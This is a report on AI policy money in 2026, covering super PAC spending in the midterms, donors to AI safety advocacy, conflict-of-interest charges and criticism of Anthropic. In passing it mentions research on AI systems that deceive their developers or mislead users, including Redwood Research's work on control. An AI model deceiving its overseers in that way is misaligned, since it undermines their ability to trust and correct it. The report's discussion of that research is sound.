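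Most of the policies did not change. Where they did, the side with more money, members or lobbyists was only slightly more likely to get its way. One reason is that rich and poor groups were often on the same side. Another is that defending an existing policy is easier than changing it, because a bill has to get past many points where opponents can stop it.

Baumgartner and his colleagues did not conclude that wealth is harmless. Wealthy interests won many of the earlier contests that shaped existing policy, so they may do well simply by keeping it as it is. The study also covered only issues that somebody was actively lobbying on, so it left out demands that had no organised supporter.

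The status quo favors different sides in different AI disputes. Opponents of a federal safety law only have to prevent Congress from passing one. Supporters of preemption need Congress to act, because state laws stay in force if it doesn't. Groups with large budgets should therefore look more successful in the first dispute than in the second, even if lobbying has little effect on either.

Events in the first half of 2026 fit that pattern. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told the Financial Times that the industry had clearly lost its fight in Congress against state AI laws. But she said that little else had changed on regulation and that the industry had had a good quarter overall, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Kak believes lobbying is why Washington has relied on mild signals from the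 executive branch instead of enforceable rules. She may be right, but congressional deadlock would also lead to both the industry's defeat and the lack of enforceable rules, and the spending reports can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Gregory Allen, who runs a technology policy research firm, said in the same article that federal AI policy increasingly resembles letters to individual companies rather than rules that apply to everyone. Baumgartner's study followed disputes with many participants, where one group's lobbyists often cancel out another's. A company seeking an export licence or an exemption for its own model, by contrast, may face no organised opponent, and it alone gets the benefit. Lobbying could matter more in such cases than in Congress, but outsiders have little chance of finding out from a report that lists only "export controls" and a department's name.

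## What campaign-finance records show

Election spending leaves a more detailed record than lobbying. Super PACs report which candidate each advertisement supports or opposes, so outsiders can compare the spending with the election results. Two networks did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms, one favouring lighter regulation and the other stronger safeguards.

### Who paid

Leading the Future wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The network's lead super PAC passes most of its money to two affiliates, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A third affiliate, Building the Future, promotes data centres and began running advertisements in October. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*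 (2025).

Four people supplied nearly all of the lead super PAC's money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The committee had raised about $76 million by mid-October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, so the four gave almost 99% of it. They gave as individuals, and the money did not come from OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz.

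The network advertised much larger sums, first $125 million and later $140 million. The news site NOTUS reported that the $125 million included money for affiliated nonprofits, and some of the $140 million was only a commitment. The super PAC had received $75.5 million by the end of March, so it raised less than $500,000 over the next six months.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), leads the opposing network. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, run it. Its three super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June.

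The two networks are closer on policy than their rivalry suggests. Both want some rules, including protection for children online. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, denied in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that the group opposes state laws as such, and Carson accepted that a comprehensive federal law could override those laws. The networks differ mainly over how much Congress must do before it restricts the states.

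### Anthropic's $40 million

News reports put Anthropic's support for Public First Action at either $20 million or $40 million, depending mostly on when they were published. Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million on February 12 (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million on July 21 (Anthropic, 2026). In June, when Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, a person familiar with the matter told Axios (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*) that Anthropic had given nothing since February, so the company's share was then about a quarter. The second gift would have raised it to at most 40%, so Scripps News was probably wrong to attribute half of the $80 million to Anthropic.

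The July announcement says neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The February announcement does not mention this limit, and Bloomberg Government reported the first gift as money for candidates who favour AI safety. A Public First spokesman had confirmed the limit to CNBC by early July. The limit may reflect legal caution as well as principle, since federal contractors are barred from giving to super PACs.

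The limit does not entirely separate Anthropic from the network's election work. If the company pays for public education, Public First Action can spend other donors' money on elections. Spending on education also lets the nonprofit do more election work, which is not allowed to be its main activity. It would therefore be wrong to say either that Anthropic's $40 million bought campaign advertisements or that it had no effect on them.

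Public filings don't identify the original donors of much of the money that did buy advertisements. Between April and June, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit and $3.3 million from Public First PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The filings show that the $3.3 million came largely from Anthropic executives and employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Employees of Google and OpenAI also gave. For the nearly $10 million, about three-quarters of the total, the filings list only the nonprofit as the source.

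Leading the Future's accounts show its donors more clearly than its spending. American Mission and Think Big paid a combined $38.7 million to two newly formed Delaware companies for services ranging from consulting to advertising, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that the arrangement hides the real suppliers. Leading the Future has called its practices legal, and the commission has too few members to rule on the complaint.

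### Guardrails Alliance and Meta's committees

Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. The new group's backers include union members, AI safety researchers, OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The group had less than $400,000 at the end of June. It later spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost.

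Meta concentrated on state races, where legislators were writing AI laws that could affect it. The company set aside $65 million for its own super PACs and joined Google in funding California Leads, a $10 million committee. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists $45 million in American Tech Excellence and $20 million in META California, with smaller committees for Texas and Illinois. As of that count, the two large committees were inactive and Meta's groups had spent only $1.9 million.

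Meta's decision to fund its own committees fits Olson's theory that a firm with enough at stake may act alone. Money in a committee's account can influence legislators before anyone spends it, so the $65 million and the much smaller amount spent measure different things.

### Which side spent more

The side that wanted regulation spent more, according to the most widely reported totals. NDTV Profit reported spending of more than $63 million by Public First, based on the group's own figure, and at least $54 million by Leading the Future. Counts that try to isolate spending for and against candidates produce different results.

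| Count | For lighter regulation | For stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-innovation and pro-safety PACs, late June | $22 million | nearly $28 million |
| Groups on each side, late October | about $36 million | about $25.6 million |
| The two networks' reported totals after the election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |

The June figures come from Transformer's tracker, as reported in Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, and the October figures appear in UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections*. Spending in favour of safeguards can't have fallen between June and October, so the two trackers must have included different groups. The June count probably included smaller committees that the October count left out.

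Other figures support the October count for the two networks themselves. They spent $50.7 million in primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, so Public First spent about $23.3 million. In the general election, Leading the Future spent roughly $10 million more, while Public First had spent $1.1 million by October 26. This brings the totals to about $37 million for Leading the Future and $24 million for Public First.

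Public First's $63 million must therefore include a lot besides federal advertisements for and against candidates, perhaps public education, state races and overhead. Transfers between committees can also inflate totals. By mid-October, Leading the Future's lead committee had paid out $52 million, including $47 million to other committees, so adding that to the affiliates' spending would count the same money twice.

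Smaller groups may have put the pro-regulation side ahead again. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, citing a tracker that the technology writer Molly White runs at Citation Needed. The same tracker put Leading the Future's share at $37.3 million. That leaves about $42 million for everyone else, most of it probably from supporters of regulation. The safest conclusion is that the two sides spent roughly equal amounts on the election, and that Leading the Future spent more than Public First on directly supporting and attacking candidates.

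### Why win rates mislead

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them (59%) won. Leading the Future's count was 41 of 48 (85%) a few days after the election, when two of its races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were still undecided. Winning both would have raised its count to 43 of 48 (90%).

These percentages depend heavily on which candidates a group chooses. Suppose a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 43 of the 48 to win. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its record is close to what a committee with no influence might have achieved.

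Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates. White is a longstanding critic of the industry, but the calculation does not depend on her opinion of it.

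A better measure is how much money went to competitive races. Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that just 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, including about $2.3 million (31%) on competitive races.

The 5% figure is somewhat unfair to the networks, because many congressional seats are so safe for one party that its primary decides who wins. Most of the $50.7 million the networks spent on primaries went to races with uncertain outcomes. If AI money changed who entered Congress, it most likely did so in those races. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, narrowly won her primary after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help her. The money could have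 decided a race that close, though the result alone can't show that it did.

Winning candidates also don't always support their backers' policies. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Public First, which is on the other side of the policy dispute, had also advertised for Donalds, so both groups could count his election as a victory.

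### The Bores race in New York

Alex Bores, a state legislator, ran in the June primary for New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of New York's frontier safety law than the one the governor signed. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Counts based on FEC records put spending by Public First's Democratic committee alone at $13 million, and spending by all the AI committees that supported him at nearly $19 million.

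Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had defeated its main target despite being outspent, but the winner was another supporter of AI regulation. Lasher had also sponsored the state law and supported a pause in building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from them.

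The effect of the $8 million is unclear. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and that the backlash had brought him close to winning. Calvin supports Bores, however, and a little-known candidate can also rise in the polls by campaigning. Both networks were spending in the same race, so their effects are difficult to separate. The attacks may have helped Bores by bringing him attention or hurt him by putting voters off.

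The attack more clearly hurt the people who funded it. Brockman withdrew a plan to give another $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, a Democratic investor who had given to the network, said in October that he would not give again. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days in June, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending. They had a reason to say so, but the timing fits their explanation.

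### The Graham race in South Carolina

Leading the Future's biggest general-election expense was the Senate race in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Building the Future spent $2.51 million of that, according to Transformer's tracker. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

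The spending records do not prove Brad Carson's claim that the result showed supporting data centres can't help a candidate. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the money arrived in the last weeks, when Graham already appeared to be in danger. A committee that backs struggling candidates will lose more often than one that backs favourites, even if its advertisements win votes. Graham might have lost by more without the late spending.

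Democrats also gained ground across the country. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters were punishing only the industry's favourites, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better. A general swing against the party would explain their defeats at least as well as a backlash against the industry, although voters' dislike of data centres may have contributed to that swing. Still, $4.8 million was not enough to protect a candidate in a strongly Republican state.

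### Advertisements about other subjects

Most voters who saw the networks' advertisements would not have learned that AI companies or investors had an interest in the race. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs with names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent more than $2.8 million to help at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. Their advertisements did not mention AI. Jenkins reported a similar pattern in more than 175 state and federal advertisements collected by the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies.

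The advertisers wanted to elect or defeat particular candidates, so they used whatever subjects moved votes. In the early primaries these included immigration and health care, according to Political Bytes (2026). Rogelberg cites polling in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. An advertisement about preemption would therefore waste money on most viewers, whichever side paid for it.

The industry had another reason to avoid mentioning AI. In a survey of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed that person. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the survey, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. The true effect is therefore probably smaller, though even a small one would be a reason to leave AI out.

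This fits Culpepper's argument that business does best when an issue gets little attention. But if a candidate wins with the help of advertisements about immigration, the result is not evidence that voters support or oppose AI regulation.

### Fairshake, and what a threat can buy

The AI networks copied their method from Fairshake, which supports friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against a few opponents. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $133 million in 2024, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. They spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and about $10 million to oppose Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and both candidates lost. Fairshake's advertisements avoided mentioning crypto (Fortune, 2024). Congress later passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, a kind of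 digital currency.

In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to defeat him. Other things had also changed, above all the national mood, which favoured Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026. But if the industry's money had been the main cause of Brown's defeat in 2024, the larger sum it spent in 2026 should have had a better chance of defeating him again. Fairshake may have received credit in 2024 for a result that would have happened anyway.

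That credit can still be valuable. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill knows that a senator who displeased the industry lost his seat in Ohio, but not how much Fairshake's money mattered. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that much super PAC spending is meant as a signal to other politicians.

Suppose that sponsoring a strict AI bill brings a 10% chance that a political committee will run an $8 million campaign against the sponsor, and that such a campaign would cut the sponsor's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers the chance of winning by 2 points on average, which might be enough for a cautious legislator to leave the bill to someone else. The committee would have influenced the law without spending anything on that legislator's race. If an opposing group promises help that would undo half the damage, the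 average drop is 1 point. If the attack brings the sponsor donations and attention, as Calvin believes happened with Bores, there may be no drop at all.

Public First presents its spending as this kind of insurance. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, enough for two more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores. It also has the easier task in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to advance, so 41 cautious senators could block a safety law. Those 41 could include senators the network had never supported.

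Nobody has shown that the threat of pro-AI spending has kept legislators from writing AI bills. A bill that a legislator decides not to write leaves no record, and the known cases are mixed. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the best-known state AI laws, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at an advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, even before the Bores primary, that the crypto method does not work for AI. One likely reason is that few voters had strong opinions about crypto, whereas many worry about AI and resent its data centres, so spending against a candidate could help that candidate and weaken the threat.

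### What this means for Olson's theory

The pro-regulation side spent roughly as much as the industry side, and by some counts more. This appears at first to contradict Olson's theory, which implies that advocates of a diffuse benefit should be short of money.

Most of the public did free-ride, however. The filings give no indication that millions of small gifts funded Public First. Its known money came mainly from one large company and from well-paid employees of AI developers, which supports the earlier prediction that a few patrons would pay for AI safety campaigns. The result counts only against the simpler theory that diffuse interests are always outspent, which Olson did not hold.

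In its February announcement, Anthropic denied that the policies it supports were for its own benefit and noted that they would bring it more scrutiny. But many rules that bring a company more scrutiny hurt its competitors more, and a company of Anthropic's size would need only a small commercial advantage to recover $40 million. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen and Horowitz, whose $50 million is small beside the billions their firm has invested in AI. Donation records cannot separate belief from self-interest in either case.

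The midterms were therefore a poor test of industry against the public. People who had made money from technology paid for much of both campaigns, though Anthropic's money does not explain the size of the pro-regulation campaign. Without the company's first $20 million, Public First Action would still have raised about $60 million by the end of June, mostly from donors it has not named. Neither campaign was large by the standards of American elections. The AI super PACs' $79 million was less than 3% of the $3.1 billion that independent groups had spent on congressional races by late October.

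## Who funds AI safety advocacy, and what critics conclude from it

A few rich donors also pay for most of the research, training and advocacy that AI safety groups do between elections. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Those causes include global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI.

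Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may deceive their developers, is due more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is due $68 million over three years.

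Three other donors appear in most accounts. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, gave through a fund attached to his crypto exchange, FTX. He and his colleagues put more than $530 million into AI organisations and researchers, according to The Seattle Times' *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto empire has disrupted AI*. At least $500 million of that bought a stake in Anthropic, which left about $30 million at most for everyone else.

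Some of Coefficient's grants are not public, as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted, and Public First Action has not named most of its donors. Even so, the claim that a few rich people fund AI safety work is largely true. Olson's theory predicts this pattern for any cause whose benefits are spread thinly across many people.

### What the billion-dollar estimate counts

The best-known funding total comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology and criticizes the safety movement. She estimated in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that effective altruism had put half a billion dollars into work on "AI existential risk" since 2014. Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to give wherever their money will do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. Weiss-Blatt used grant databases and funders' websites, and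 left out work on discrimination, privacy, disinformation and jobs.

A later version of her estimate came to $883 million. Neither version included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, as she pointed out in a post on X preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*. Adding it gives

$500 million + $665 million = $1.165 billion

$883 million + $665 million = $1.548 billion

and hence her summary of "over $1 billion".

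Most of the estimate consists of grants that funders paid out, but it also includes the $665 million gift that one institute received and could save, spend or pass on. If the institute passed some of it to another group on the list, the same dollars could be counted twice. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also returned $1.25 million of the FTX money, which its predecessor had received from FTX's foundation, according to Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF*.

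A total of $1 billion for the whole field is now too low, since Coefficient's own figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to more than $1.5 billion. Critics mischaracterize the sum when they describe it as money for propaganda or lobbying, because it also includes research grants, such as those for studying why a model misleads its users. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation together spent at most about $3.1 million on federal lobbying, less than 1% of what Coefficient committed that year to technical work, security and fieldbuilding.

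Research can still shape policy, and funders hope it will. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance, credited progress on chip export controls and the European Union's draft code for AI developers to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years" (*lukeprog's quick takes*). A critic could fairly count some of that work as influence even though none of it appears in a lobbying report. Nobody has divided the billion dollars into research, training, public education and advocacy, so the share that went to political work is unknown.

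The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a much larger figure in *The $43 Billion Machine*, counting $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged. The amount spent includes $3.9 billion in Coefficient grants for all causes, and the group also counted political gifts from donors such as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The amount pledged matches an estimate of what Anthropic's seven founders would give away if they kept a promise to donate 80% of their wealth. That estimate appeared in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The founders can revoke the promise, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, and they may give to any cause they like. A Bull Moose Project press release described all the money already spent as support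 for "Democrats and left-wing causes", although the total includes grants for global health.

### The Horizon fellows

Open Philanthropy's funding of policy fellowships has involved much less money but caused more argument in Washington. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government and pays their salaries. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

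Federal law allows such arrangements, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a similar programme. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue policy goals, choose the offices where fellows work or screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also promising "ideological diversity".

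Open Philanthropy also funded some of the experts whom legislators consult. It gave the think tank RAND $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed colleagues elsewhere a plan for licensing AI developers and told them that about 40 congressional aides had already seen it. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said that the plan was unfinished and that funders had no say in the organisation's recommendations.

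These facts show that one donor had bought unusual access, but not that a fellow changed a bill. Congress has not passed a licensing law. Zwetsloot argued in defence that Congress has too few technical staff of its own and would otherwise depend on company lobbyists. He was probably right about the shortage, but a legislator could agree and still want someone else to pay the salaries.

### The charge from two directions

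In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Clark had just published an essay arguing that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and do not fully understand the result. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, sided with Sacks and described the safety lobby as a natural ally of the left that had lost power but kept its money and organisation. Krishnan has since left the White House, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172*.

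A few weeks later Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he used Weiss-Blatt's research to blame Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists. Survey evidence is needed to determine whether a campaign created that distrust. By August 2026 he was again accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet (Fortune, 2026).

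Civil-rights researchers had made a similar accusation from the opposite side of the debate. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that attention to extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench a few large companies. The European watchdog AlgorithmWatch argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of extinction helped companies avoid binding rules. It cited a September 2023 speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and then praised voluntary commitments.

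Sacks and AlgorithmWatch agree that fear of AI serves the industry, but Sacks expects it to produce strict rules, while AlgorithmWatch blames it for weak ones. The same law can't easily be an example of both, so anyone making the charge has to specify which law they mean.

Clark replied to Sacks that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, and that the company supported a federal standard. In June 2023 he had opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition counts against the simplest version of the charge, since a licence is the barrier to entry most useful to an established developer. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of a technology that could also bring large benefits. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, had argued earlier that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and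 leave start-ups alone, though whether they do depends on where a law sets its thresholds.

Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, concluded from his long experience with corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He may well be right, but a sincere company can still profit from the rules it asks for. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks their worry makes their work worse, because a worried company that keeps building gives everyone else permission to build too.

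### Who would profit

Moskovitz had a financial stake in the rules for AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and that Tallinn was also an early investor.

Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any return would go to philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Forbes estimated that the shares came to at most 0.8% of the company, as reported in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's November share sale, that would be worth

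0.008 × $1.5 trillion = $12 billion.

If a safety law hurt Anthropic's rivals and raised Anthropic's value by 1%, the nonprofit would gain up to $120 million. If a law slowed every frontier developer and cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the nonprofit would lose up to $1.2 billion. Moskovitz asks for something closer to the second law, having told the Times that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". He risks little by saying so while such a law is unlikely to pass, but it would be a strange request from someone trying to increase the value of the shares.

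Giving the shares away removes the couple's personal profit but not every conflict of interest, because the causes the nonprofit supports will still have more money if Anthropic does well. The couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check which safety groups might benefit.

Open Philanthropy has also had personal and financial ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works for Anthropic. In 2023 Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while running Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. These connections could explain shared beliefs or easy access, but a marriage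 is not evidence that a particular grant was a favour.

Money from Anthropic's founders and employees could soon matter more than Moskovitz's. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price and that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some will give to global health or animal welfare. So most of this money has not reached safety groups, and nobody knows how much will.

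The prospect of donations from Anthropic's employees could affect nonprofits before any money arrives. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that developers hire outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Transformer reported that Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares would meet the policy's standard even if most of its donors owned shares.

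METR is the main test case. Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, alleged in September 2026 that money from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pays METR to produce favourable reviews of Anthropic. Protos repeated the allegation without checking it. Coefficient, which supports METR, has denied that it received the shares, so that part of Bass's argument is unproven. Still, if Moskovitz and his wife have billions of dollars in one nonprofit, they can afford to give more through another. METR refuses payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models, and it had announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR also questioned the methods behind Anthropic's latest risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A paid advocate would have little reason to question the methods, although the conclusion Anthropic needed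 was that the risk was low.

### The accusers' stakes

The people who make the profit charge also have money at stake. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict and said public service had cost him money. According to the Inquirer, he has since left office and started an AI super PAC. Before joining the White House, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future.

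Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, has complained about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" (Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*). Leading the Future funds his group, which almost certainly has other, undisclosed donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

| Party | Financial stake | How policy could raise its value | Disclosure or safeguard |
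|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Up to 0.8% of Anthropic, now in a nonprofit | Rules that burden Anthropic's rivals more | They gave up personal profit but have not named the nonprofit |
| Anthropic's founders | About $140 billion in shares at the offering price | The same | A revocable pledge to give away 80% |
| AI safety groups | Grants and salaries, perhaps future gifts from Anthropic staff | Public alarm that attracts donors | Varies; METR refuses payment from AI companies |
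| Sacks | Hundreds of investments with AI ties in 2025 | Light rules that help AI start-ups grow | Ethics waivers while in office |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Their firm's AI investments, worth billions | The same | Election filings name them as donors |

Sacks and the two investors could profit more directly than most safety groups, because the policy they want would save their companies money. Moskovitz has a large stake, but the policy he wants would probably shrink it. Anthropic's founders are harder to place because they could gain from a rule their company already meets but lose a great deal from one that slowed it down.

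### Evidence of independence

Safety groups attacked Anthropic just before the largest share sale in history, which they would be unlikely to do if they were a front for the company. On November 18, 2026, the day before trading began, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concluded that it is "not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed on the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 had signed within a week.

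The Center for AI Safety said in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" the coalition, but wrote in its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that it had led the statement. Because the center accuses others of misleading branding, it should have been clear about its own role from the start.

Irving's signature is better evidence of independence than most. His organisation had recently received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, and he still signed a statement against a company that Coefficient's main donor had helped start. The Center for AI Safety has itself received more than $12 million from Coefficient, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. Other signatories had business reasons to sign. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded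 xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The list of signatories therefore shows that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, including some outside the safety movement.

The signatories' complaint about self-serving regulation is close to Sacks's, but they do not identify the regulation in their statement. Other advocates have been more specific. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, partly because it would have overridden much state law. Amodei answered at length, listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as its fight with the Pentagon. On November 12, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other groups sued Anthropic and four other developers.

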